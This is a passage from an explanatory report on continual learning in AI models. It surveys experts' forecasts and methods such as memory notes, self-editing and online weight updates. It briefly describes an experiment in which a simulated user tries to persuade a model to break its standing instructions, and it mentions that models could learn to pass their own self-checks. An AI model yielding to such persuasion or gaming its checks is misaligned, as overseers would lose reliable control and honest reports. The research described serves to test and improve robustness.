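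Patel chose 2032 even though he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models. He noted that seven years is a long time and that seven years earlier the first GPT model had only just come out. He also stressed how uncertain he was. He thought a dangerous superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough that people should prepare for it, but also that if learning on the job had not arrived by the early 2030s, it might take much longer. Developers had been more than quadrupling the computing power used to train the leading models each year. He thought this could not continue beyond 2030, so he expected the yearly chance of a breakthrough to fall after that.

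### The same forecast six months later

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site on 2 December, Patel noted that the labs were spending heavily on environments in which models rehearse particular office skills. He argued that this money is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close.

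Patel used a dinner conversation to illustrate what he meant by on-the-job skills. A biologist said her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares slides differently and has many other small tasks like this. In his view, building a training pipeline for each task would cost more than it saved, and companies employ people because they can learn the work without one.

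He considered the reply that teaching a skill once, in training, is cheaper than having every copy learn it at every company. He agreed for common tools such as web browsers but thought that most jobs depend far more on company-specific skills, which seems right. The dilemma is weaker, because a lab might spend money on rehearsed skills to have something to sell next year while fully expecting a better method later. We can therefore infer little from its spending about what its researchers believe.

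Patel also rejected the explanation that companies are slow to adopt new technology. He borrowed an argument from Steven Byrnes, the critic of Silver and Sutton's reward proposal, that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately and an AI with human abilities should be able to do so even more easily, since it could read a company's entire message history in minutes. The comparison ignores some obstacles, such as who is liable for an AI's mistakes, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say the models of 2025 were already good enough.

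In his new forecast, a lab would probably release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, and this would count as real progress, but human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He compared it with in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers have been improving since. Counting from the essay's date, that range is the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, so his earlier date of 2032 still fits. The 2026 prediction is very easy to get right, because a lab could call almost any memory feature continual learning.

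The larger change was that he expected continual learning to solve less. In June he had called it the big bottleneck. In December he expected that by 2030 the labs would have made significant progress on it and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would still think something else was missing. He thought AGI, which he defined as the ability to fully automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs, would take a decade or two.

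### Demis Hassabis's list

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also named continual learning as one of several things still missing. Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, highlighted it and world models from a December episode of the company's podcast. Bouchard describes continual learning as learning at every moment, as people do, instead of every few months when the developer retrains the model, and adds that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" to mean the same thing.

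In a January 2025 interview, Hassabis listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the capabilities AI systems still lacked. He also said the systems were inconsistent and could not invent their own scientific conjectures. DeepMind's programs could play Go at the level of a world champion, but he doubted that any system could have invented Go, or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. He raised inconsistency again in an interview called *The future of intelligence*, saying that models can answer questions that only top students can, yet make trivial mistakes in logic when a problem is phrased a certain way.

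In January, Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, which would mean 2028 to 2030. In the second half of the year, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*, he said that the lack of continued learning put true general intelligence 5 to 10 years away, or 2030 to 2035. He may have become more cautious, or he may have been answering a slightly different question. Both estimates are for general intelligence, and he gave no date for continual learning itself.

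His criticism is more credible in one respect because he heads a lab at Google, which sells the models he was calling incomplete. But a list of unsolved problems also helps justify the research DeepMind does.

### Whether Karpathy's "decade" meant agents or AGI

Karpathy's view spread most widely through his October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. The interview's title is misleading. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, opened by asking why Karpathy had called this the decade of agents, and Karpathy said he was reacting to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents.

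Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noticed that this demanding definition differed from his own. Karpathy said nobody would hire the agents of 2025 because they were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and had no continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He thought it would take about a decade to solve all of these problems.

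In the interview, Karpathy's ten-year forecast was for agents. Much later in the conversation, he defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better, a definition people now usually narrow to work done on a computer. An agent that could be hired for any office job would meet the narrower definition, so the forecasts for agents and AGI nearly coincide. After the interview, Karpathy made the connection himself, writing on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI" (quoted in Roytburg, 2025, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*). The forecast therefore applies to both, though he explained it only for agents. Roytburg's paraphrase, that AGI is "at least" a decade away, is more pessimistic than anything Karpathy said in the interview.

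Patel asked why he expected a decade instead of one year or fifty. Karpathy said he had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, the problems seemed difficult but solvable, and if he averaged it out, it "just feels like a decade". He didn't claim the estimate was more than intuition.

Karpathy also complained in the interview that reinforcement learning rewards not only right answers but also the wrong turns that happened to come before them. He wanted methods that review an attempt and work out which parts of it were good. He expected a major update to the algorithms in this area and thought the field needed three or four or five more. Transformer reported him as saying that the field was only "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, but in the transcript he did not say that these updates would solve it.

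His comments on continual learning were more specific than most others that year. He compared a model's weights to a person's hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. Patel estimated that the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights keeps about 0.07 bits for each token it saw in pretraining. While running, it holds about 320 kilobytes of internal state for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. This difference may be why a model can seem to learn quickly within a session.

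Karpathy thinks people move the day's events from short-term to long-term memory during sleep, and language models have no such phase. He would like one in which the model reviews what happened, thinks it through, writes practice examples from it and trains on them, perhaps storing the result in a small separate set of weights for each user. He said one obstacle is that a model's output is much less varied than it looks (ChatGPT, he said, tells only about three jokes), so a model that keeps training on its own reflections gets worse. Karpathy doubted Patel's suggestion that continual learning might emerge if developers trained models across many sessions, as in-context learning had emerged from pretraining.

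### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

On the Dwarkesh Podcast on 25 November 2025, Sutskever went further than the others and changed the goal. He argued that people coined the term AGI in reaction to "narrow AI", programs that could play chess but do nothing else. Pretraining then reinforced the idea of a mind that can do everything, because more pretraining made models better at almost everything. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely instead on continual learning.

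Sutskever would therefore aim for something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows very little but could go off and become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error. Patel suggested that the goal was then a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already can, and Sutskever agreed.

His definition of success includes learning on the job, but he thinks the field lacks a more basic ability that this depends on. That ability is reliable generalization, meaning applying what one has learned in a few cases to new ones without breaking. People are much better at this than models are, and nobody knows how to build it. He expected the methods of 2025 to go some distance and then "peter out", though he thought the companies using them could still earn stupendous revenue. He expected a system that learns as well as a person,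 and becomes superhuman as a result, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, depends on this diagnosis, because there would be little reason to fund a small company with a different approach if the existing one were enough. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), it had raised $3 billion, and Sutskever told Patel that it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation when Meta offered to buy it. He described the company's approach only as a set of promising ideas about generalization, so outsiders cannot check whether they work.

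Over the previous year he had also come to put more weight on releasing such a system gradually and in advance, because he thinks even people who work on AI cannot imagine a powerful system until they see one. If the system learns its jobs after release, most of its learning would also happen during this gradual release.

### Those who thought the gap was small

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", but he did not describe that evidence. His colleague Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which quoted both men in January 2026, reported that some people online wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something that others did not. Both men work for a company that gains when investors expect rapid progress. By October 2026 the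 models in wide use still had frozen weights. Douglas could still be right, since the year is not over and "satisfying" could describe a system that works from very good notes without updating its weights.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the problem was a distraction. He called it the "ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people can't resist, and expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote that language models would transform the economy and society even if they never learned continually and stayed at about their existing level. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a long reply to Patel's June essay, he was less sceptical than Patel about how soon progress would come.

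Either Lambert or Mowshowitz could easily be right without the other. If Mowshowitz is right about how much of the economy frozen models would transform, it matters much less whether Lambert is right. If Patel is right that firms need employees who improve, Mowshowitz is probably wrong, but Lambert could still be right that scale will produce that improvement.

The most useful disagreement came from two other people, whose replies to the June essay are preserved in a copy of the text (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). One of them co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published that spring, and the content of his reply suggests he is Daniel Kokotajlo. He thought that he and Patel agreed about nearly everything except continual learning, which he gave a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's estimate of 2032.

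He expected automated research to speed up progress. AI systems would become superhuman programmers around early 2028, which would accelerate the search for better algorithms, and automating the rest of AI research would accelerate it further. Innovations that intuitively seem to belong in 2032 would then arrive later in 2028. *AI 2027* depicts an untidy transition, in which the developer adds another round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the system's own work. A more elegant method replaces this during 2027.

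The other reply is from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI safety. His own median for drastic change was about the same as Patel's, roughly 2032, but he thought that Patel had misjudged reinforcement learning. People at work, he argued, mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and a model could learn in the same way from feedback and from judging its own results. In mid-2025 models were worse than people at two parts of this:

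1. They could not check their own work robustly. A check has to stay accurate even while training rewards the model for passing it.
2. They learned little from each example, which matters most when feedback is rare.

Greenblatt thought that models were improving at both, so he saw the gap as one of degree. He suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this easy to use. He thought something other than learning held models back on most useful tasks. When they programmed without supervision, they fell short of what a person can do in three hours, which he attributed to confusion or poor agentic skills.

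He also expected developers to make up for inefficient learning by brute force, using huge numbers of practice environments and teaching each lesson once before copying it everywhere. He thought they would probably automate AI research before any system matched the best people at learning on the job.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both expected AI to do AI research before it could learn as people do, but Patel thought this very implausible. In December he compared the idea to the old joke about the shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He wrote that people have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and that he could not see how an automated researcher would find it without a child's basic learning ability.

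Patel's objection assumes that research on learning algorithms needs the same ability as learning an office job, which may not be true. Most AI experiments run on a computer, return a number and leave a written record, so they suit a system with good notes and no lasting memory. Karpathy's experience that autumn is better evidence for Patel's side. While writing nanochat, a small but complete version of the software behind a chatbot, he found the coding agents of the time of little use. He had deliberately written his own routine for synchronizing several processors instead of using a standard tool, and the models kept trying to put the standard tool back. Patel remarked that they couldn't internalize that he had his own.

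Karpathy drew a different lesson from this. He thought the models remembered too much of how people on the internet usually write such programs. He proposed removing much of a model's stored knowledge and keeping a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion weights that can think and look up the rest. Such a model might follow an unusual program more faithfully without learning anything lasting about it.

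Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was less hopeful than any of them about a quick solution. He told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out for itself what problem it is trying to solve, and take in the results without overwriting old memories. Nobody had demonstrated this. Shibhansh Dohare, whose experiments on loss of plasticity used simulated robots as well as pictures, gave one reason why specialists and commentators misunderstand each other. He said popular commentators on AI think only of language models, whereas many academics have all AI systems in mind, including robots, which can meet far more kinds of situation than a text-only system.

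### What each of them meant by the phrase

The table gives each forecast in its original form. "Missing for" shows what each person thought AI could not do without the missing ability.

| Speaker and interest | When | What was missing | Missing for | Forecast | Earlier or later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | June 2025 | Improvement on the job | Economic usefulness | Even odds by 2032, for any white-collar work | December 2025: first versions in 2026, human level 5 to 10 years more |
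| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Second half of 2025 | Continual learning, among other abilities | General intelligence | AGI in 5 to 10 years | January 2025: AGI in 3 to 5 years |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla | October 2025 | Lasting memory, computer use and more intelligence | Economic usefulness | About 10 years, for agents a company would hire | Soon after: ten years would be bullish for AGI |
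| Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Reliable generalization | General intelligence, which he redefined | 5 to 20 years, for a learner as good as a person | Had come to favour gradual release over the previous year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (probably), *AI 2027* | Mid-2025 | Flexible online learning | Economic usefulness, as in Patel's essay | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Had expected an intelligence explosion a year earlier when writing *AI 2027* |
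| Ryan Greenblatt, safety researcher | Mid-2025 | Self-checking and efficient learning | Economic usefulness, but only for some tasks | About 2032, for drastic change | – |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | August 2025 | Little | – | No date for continual learning | Reported in October 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | By January 2026 | Something solvable within a year | – | Solved in 2026 | By June 2025: reliable computer use by the end of 2026 |
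| Nathan Lambert, Allen Institute for AI | By January 2026 | Nothing beyond more scale | – | None | – |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, newsletter writer | By January 2026 | Nothing essential | – | None | Less sceptical than Patel's June essay |

The sales assistant with its memory file shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose its developer perfects the file, so that the assistant never forgets anything the manager tells it. This would answer Karpathy's complaint that one can't tell an agent something and have it remember, and would go some way towards the long-term memory Hassabis wanted. It would not satisfy Patel, whose imaginary video editor develops a feel for the channel over six months that nobody dictated to it. Sutskever would want to know whether the same assistant could learn to be a doctor. Silver and Sutton would want it to discover something about sales that nobody in the company knew.

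The speakers of 2025 differed most from Silver and Sutton on discovery. Hassabis, Silver's employer at the time, listed the ability to invent new conjectures as a separate gap, alongside memory. Patel hardly mentioned discovery, except to doubt that an automated researcher could find the algorithm for AGI. A system could plausibly be good at remembering what it learns and bad at discovery, or the reverse. An assistant might learn everything about one manager's habits but never have an original idea, while a mathematics program might prove new theorems but need the house style explained again every day.

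Averaging the dates would be a mistake because most of them refer to different things. Only Patel's 2032 and Kokotajlo's 2028 refer to the same ability at the same level, since Kokotajlo was answering Patel's forecast, and they differ mostly because of automated research. Karpathy's decade covers several missing abilities. Sutskever's range is for a complete learner that goes on to surpass people, and Hassabis's is for general intelligence. Roytburg compared Karpathy's estimate with those of Sam Altman, who expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, and Elon Musk, who expected AGI in 2025 or 2026. In her account, neither Altman nor Musk mentioned continual learning.

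The agreement among those who did mention continual learning is also not fully independent, because Patel interviewed Sutton, Karpathy, Sutskever and Douglas within a few months and often raised the subject. Karpathy brought it up in the first two minutes of their conversation as one of the things Patel had already alluded to. Hassabis is the clearest case of someone who reached a similar view separately, since he was already calling long-term memory a missing attribute in January 2025, five months before Patel's essay.

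## How can a model be made to learn after its release?

Every way of teaching a released model fits the update rule from *Continual Learning Exam*, which without the step numbers reads:

(θ, s) ← U(θ, s, e)

The process U uses new experience e to update the model's weights θ or the state s stored outside them. The state s consists of the context, the memory files, the surrounding program and the tools, all of which a developer or the agent itself can change even when the weights are frozen.

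### Five places to put one lesson

Suppose that on Friday the sales assistant exports the week's figures with the spreadsheet's export button, which drops the last column, and sends the manager a forecast without Monday's corrections. She replies that the total is wrong because the export lost a column. The experience e is the record of that session, including her reply, and the lesson is to check the last column after every export.

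Keeping the lesson in the context is enough to correct Friday's forecast, but it disappears when the session ends.

A note in a memory file remains after the session ends, but it helps only if the assistant finds it when it is relevant and applies it. A note filed under "forecast" might not turn up when the manager asks for a commission statement, even though both tasks start with the same export.

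A developer, or the assistant itself, could instead change the surrounding program so that it counts the columns before and after each export and stops if they differ. This check runs whether or not the model remembers anything, but it catches only this one mistake. A new export tool that keeps every column would remove the need for the assistant to learn anything about the problem.

The last place to store the lesson is the model's weights. A training algorithm could adjust them until the model checks its exports without a note. This usually takes many examples, and it might make the model worse at something it already did well. But the model might also apply the lesson more widely than it would apply a note, and start checking converted PDFs too.

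*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a survey from October 2026, describes the same trade-off. People can correct, date or delete a single note. A lesson stored in the weights needs no search, but people can't easily find it, let it expire or remove it. The survey also covers a halfway option, saving a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it reads) and loading them later. The model then doesn't have to reread the text, but no other model can use the activations, and people can hardly inspect them.

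### Notes with frozen weights

In July 2026, Tablan and colleagues measured how much notes alone can improve an agent's performance. They tested the agent on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Another language model plays the customer, and a program then checks whether the agent left the bank's database in the right state. The agent gets no rules in advance and has to find them by searching about 700 policy documents. Mistral Large, a model that companies can download and run themselves, succeeded in only 6.4% of attempts without memory, and published results for leading models were around 25%.

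After each conversation, the agent learns how it did, writes one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", and adds it to a store. It can't save anything during a conversation, which keeps confident mistakes out of the store. In later conversations, it must decide for itself to search the store. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, and each task came up four times, with the customer behaving a little differently each time. The comparison agent could search the same policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.

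| | No memory | Told only right or wrong | Also given the correct actions after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, successful attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large, tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, successful attempts | 24.8% | not run | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, tasks solved at least once | 40 | not run | 62 |

Mistral Large's best result was 2.6 times its result without memory, but the agent that achieved it received the right answer after each failure. An agent told only whether it had succeeded reached 1.6 times the result without memory. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and five when told only whether it had succeeded. An agent told only that it failed can record what to avoid, but not what to do instead. Once the agent without corrections had solved a task, it solved it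 again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections. This is probably because the tasks it could solve alone were easier.

Tablan and colleagues argue that the store is more than a list of answers to repeated questions, because a rule helps only if the agent recognises that it applies to the customer it is talking to. They also tested whether one model could use another's rules. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, far better than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it read Mistral's. A company could therefore change models and keep at least some of what the old one had learned, which is harder when the lessons are stored in the weights.

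The experiment does not show an agent getting better at banking. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet both models did about as well on first attempts as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. That may be right, but it would mean the gains come from meeting the same situation again, and they acknowledge that they did not measure unfamiliar kinds of task. The feedback was also always correct, which a bank could not count on from real customers, and they ran each condition only once.

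Notes can also do harm. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large solved without memory, it still solved 10 or 11 with it, a loss that could be chance. The harm is clearer in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of program repair. The agent fixes nine kinds of faulty programs, such as ones that sort things in the wrong order. Over 12 rounds, a model with frozen weights keeps rewriting a 360-character instruction to itself. Before a new version takes effect, a program tests it on problems of the current kind and of the kinds already met.

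An agent that used its current instruction for every task scored 0.713 on average, worse than the 0.775 of an agent that never updated its instruction. When the agent stored each instruction by the kind of problem it came from and used it only for that kind, the average rose to 0.816. The instructions were the same, so the difference came entirely from where the agent used them. In 27 further runs, with the kinds of problem in random order, an agent that stored instructions by kind scored 0.055 higher than one that never learned. However, the benchmark labels each problem by kind, whereas a sales manager's requests have no such labels.

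This form of learning can also lead to forgetting. As a store of notes grows, an old note may rank so low in search results that the agent never retrieves it again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

### Training the weights on experience

The record of Friday's failure is poor training material because it mostly shows the assistant doing the wrong thing, and the only useful part is one sentence from the manager. Methods that change the weights therefore differ mainly in how they turn such a record into useful training data.

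SEAL, which MIT researchers described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), lets a model write its own training notes. Given a passage of text, the model writes several alternative sets of notes, called self-edits, and may also choose training settings. A program fine-tunes the model on each set, then asks it questions about the passage without showing the text. The scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, which gradually teaches the model to write notes it learns more from. After this training, its share of correct answers rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Notes by GPT-4.1, a strong OpenAI model of the time, worked less well.

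This result suggests that a model can learn how to study. But the loop needs questions with known answers, and the sales assistant has none for the export button. The loop also needs a round of fine-tuning for every set of notes it tries. The reward measures how well the model does on the current task, so the basic loop doesn't favour notes that preserve older abilities.

A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), used Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with about eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. It points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the software around the model. In SEAL, the model chooses only the data and some settings for a training procedure that people have fixed, so it controls what goes into U but not U itself.

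*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to train a model without a reward, using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees the task and an expert's worked example, while the student sees only the task. Training moves the student's output towards the teacher's until the model no longer needs the example. The sales assistant, which produces a correct export when the note is in its context, could be trained in the same way to do so without the note. This is close to the sleep phase that Karpathy wanted for language models.

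CLaaS, a system built by Fallah and colleagues in June 2026, trains an agent while people are using it. When a session ends, the system saves the record and a score in a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Meanwhile, a second process repeatedly draws random records from the buffer to adjust an adapter, a small set of extra weights alongside the model's frozen weights. The system then loads the new adapter into the running service.

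Some standard training methods have a model attempt the same problem many times and compare the attempts, but a company can't rerun a conversation with a customer. CLaaS instead keeps each record in its buffer and reuses it for several updates. In one version, results improved as records stayed available for longer, up to 25 updates, but training collapsed when they stayed much longer. By then, the records reflected the behaviour of an outdated version of the model.

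Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on 100 scenarios with Qwen3-8B, using two graphics processors. The model had to obey complicated standing instructions while another model, playing a user, tried to persuade it to break them and changed its attacks as the defence improved. These attacks cut the untrained model's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. The researchers split the scenarios into five groups of 20 so that, after each group, they could test the model on both the scenarios it had already seen and those it hadn't.

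| | Examples in the context | Best version of CLaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Success on groups not yet met | 28.3% | 61.2% |
| Average loss on groups already met, in percentage points | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Final success on all groups | 24.1% | 75.2% |

CLaaS beat only a weak form of text memory. Putting examples in the context left the model slightly worse off than giving it no help. Those examples came from other scenarios, whereas Tablan and colleagues had their agent turn each session into a short rule. The study didn't test a stronger form of text memory, so the apparently decisive advantage of training the weights might not hold against one. The forgetting score covers only earlier scenarios of the same task, so it can't show whether the model got worse at other things, such as arithmetic or French.

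Researchers at Google took a different approach in 2025 with Nested Learning, which tries to prevent forgetting through the design of the network. It divides what the network stores into blocks, some of which update constantly and others rarely. A passing detail from Friday's session would alter the fast blocks and leave older knowledge in the slow ones alone. The blocks can also modify their own update rules, so the system learns U itself. Sutton's plan to give every weight its own step size has a similar aim. Google's team tested Nested Learning in an experimental model called Hope, but that test is far from showing that it would protect a large commercial model through thousands of unplanned updates.

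Some methods train the model while it is answering. *Continual Learning in Transition*, an August 2026 survey, describes one in which the model predicts each next token of the text it is reading and adjusts some of its weights, so that the weights absorb a long document as the model reads it. In another, TTRL, the model answers questions that have no known answer and is trained on a signal from its own attempts. The survey counts such methods as continual learning only if the changes last and affect later behaviour. A version called In-place TTT resets its weights after every input, so it helps the model read the current input but carries nothing over to the next.

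### Retraining on usage data

Developers can also wait until they train the next version. They collect records of sessions from users who allow it, remove what they don't want, and train on the rest along with other data. Mixing new material with old reduces forgetting, and developers can test the new version before anyone uses it. In terms of the rule, U runs rarely and on a very large e from many users. Updates are usually months apart, though Cursor, which makes programming tools, has updated its own model from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

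*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models can keep learning without a breakthrough, through a combination of notes and regular new releases. The notes would hold what an assistant has learned about one company, and each new model would bring more general intelligence, inherit the notes and compress them. The essay roughly estimates how long the notes would fit in a model's context. A model with a context of a million tokens might keep half of it free for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the other half fills up in 50 days, by which time a better model may be out. At a more realistic 1,000 tokens a day in total, it would take 500 days.

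A footnote in the essay says that if the interval between releases shrank to a day or an hour, the process would be functionally identical to continual learning.

One commenter on the essay argues that new releases aren't continual learning, because developers don't train on an individual user's context and so a better model has learned nothing from that user's deployment. He uses the term for systems that learn automatically from data they encounter after release. Another commenter points out that businesses can't let a developer train on all their internal records, and that many individuals don't want to. A third considers new releases true continual learning in his case, because he publishes nearly everything he writes, including his website's documentation, and each new generation of models has been trained on more of it.

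They are partly arguing about what counts as the learner. Retraining teaches a developer's line of models about its users in general, but it probably won't teach the sales assistant about one company's export button, because the record of Friday's session is one among millions, if it is in the training data at all. Subramani and colleagues consider learning more continual when updates are frequent and each draws on little experience, so retraining every few hours is much closer to continual learning than retraining every few months.

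### Are good notes enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that existing methods can train models to write better notes. After finishing a task, the model would write notes, and a fresh copy would attempt another task with the notes in view. The reward would combine the scores on both tasks, minus a penalty for length. Most of the later tasks would resemble the earlier one, but the essay suggests that about 10% should be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. In principle, this would address the problem that Cheng and colleagues found, but the author had not tried it.

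The essay also questions the comparison with people. People can keep only about ten things in mind at once, so they have to store the rest in long-term memory. If they could keep a million things in mind, they might not need to. The author accepts that notes don't make a model more intelligent, and relies on the next release for that.

Steven Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's reward proposal, thinks models can learn much less from notes. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that a model cannot learn how to keep learning by imitating text. A person's brain changes over months of studying a subject, but a model trained on her writing learns only from the text. Once its weights are frozen, the model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations.

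Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers remove all traces of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a language model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Almost every sentence in the books connects one unfamiliar concept to another, so a reader who knows none of the concepts cannot understand it.

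His technical reason is that a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Someone can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If a chain of new concepts is longer than the layers allow, the model can't reach the end of it.

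A commenter replied that the model can write its conclusions down. The top layer's conclusions become text that the bottom layer reads at the next step, so the chain of reasoning can be as long as needed. Byrnes answered that this text only adds to the textbook. The model has to interpret all of it again from the beginning at each new token, whereas the human student already understands last week's notes when she opens them.

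The commenter conceded that models at the time were bad at this. But he thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, and to look for a better explanation when it notices that it doesn't understand. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as linear algebra from scratch, because models already know the relevant mathematics from pretraining.

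The disagreement depends on whether any text could teach a model to use a new set of concepts in a single reading, and nobody had tested this. Byrnes offers indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on pretraining data and the trouble models have with unusual private software. This evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that models were still poor at using long contexts. A model that proves new theorems with familiar concepts wouldn't settle the question either, because his claim concerns concepts missing from the training data.

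Another commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA, a February 2026 method from Sakana AI. It trains a second network to predict, almost instantly, the adapter that a long run of fine-tuning on a document would produce. Byrnes replied that this did not meet his definition of real continual learning. His argument about imitation does not cover a program that trains a language model in a loop on its own new material, because the learning would then come from the program. But he doesn't expect this to work either, because he believes that a closed system of language models can't come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own weights.

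Most office work doesn't seem to need what Byrnes says is impossible. The export button, the refund rule and the bank's policies all use concepts the model already has, and notes can plausibly convey them. Harder cases fall in between, such as one discussed in the comments on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, in which a model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game but plays it badly. The essay's author thinks the model would keep improving with notes on its mistakes. The commenter who doesn't count new releases as learning doubts that it would approach the best human players after seeing a similar number of games, because much of their skill can't usefully be written down.

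*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the related point that changing the weights could give a model new abstractions instead of new uses for old ones. Patel's video editor, who gets a feel for a channel over six months, probably belongs in this middle group. The dispute depends a lot on how many jobs need skills of that kind, and neither side has tried to count them.

### When the weights have to change

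Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods in July 2026 by running each through the same sequences of tasks with the same model, Qwen3-8B. Two rewrite the model's instructions or keep a playbook of advice, two use ordinary fine-tuning or self-distillation, two use reinforcement learning or a related method, and two compress material into small additions or temporary changes to the weights. The researchers grouped the tests by what changes in the world.

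| What changes | Test | What worked best | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation | Rewritten instructions helped with finance, then lost the gain |
| Particular facts | Monthly changes to Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation damaged facts that had not changed |
| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation and one compression method | Instructions and reinforcement learning did worse on later years |
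| The agent's own surroundings | Chains of up to ten steps in an email program | Playbook and fine-tuning both helped | Success still fell sharply as chains grew longer |

The Wikipedia test shows most clearly why no single method won. Harrington and colleagues took facts that had changed between late November 2025 and February 2026 and tested how well a model learned them under each method, and whether it still knew facts that had stayed the same. With rewritten instructions, the model learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its previous version, that score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers call the failure to revise the right belief "catastrophic memorizing". The sales assistant would have the same problem if the software company repaired the export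 button. Somebody could quickly delete a note about the button, but undoing a habit in the weights would take more training.

Harrington and colleagues conclude that in most of these situations rewriting a model's instructions is not enough, and that its weights need to change. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The optimiser that rewrote the instructions was not given the unchanged facts, so nothing pushed it to preserve them. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, accepted a new instruction only after testing it on earlier kinds of problem. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and Harrington and colleagues ran it without its step-by-step reasoning. They warn that the ranking of methods might change for larger models, which are better at using notes.

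On the email test, which they consider closest to real use, a playbook of notes distilled from earlier attempts raised the success rate of a larger model, with 32 billion weights, from 32.4% to 46.5% on chains of three steps. Fine-tuning helped Qwen3-8B more, taking it from zero to 40.0% on the same chains. But it was trained on a stronger agent's successful attempts, so it learned by imitation and not from its own experience.

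## Do today's agents learn from experience, and have they needed to?

In 2026, several research groups tested whether the agents people use get better with practice. They gave an agent a series of related tasks and checked whether working on the early ones helped it with the later ones. The agents' weights stayed frozen in all the tests, so they could learn only through their context, notes and files.

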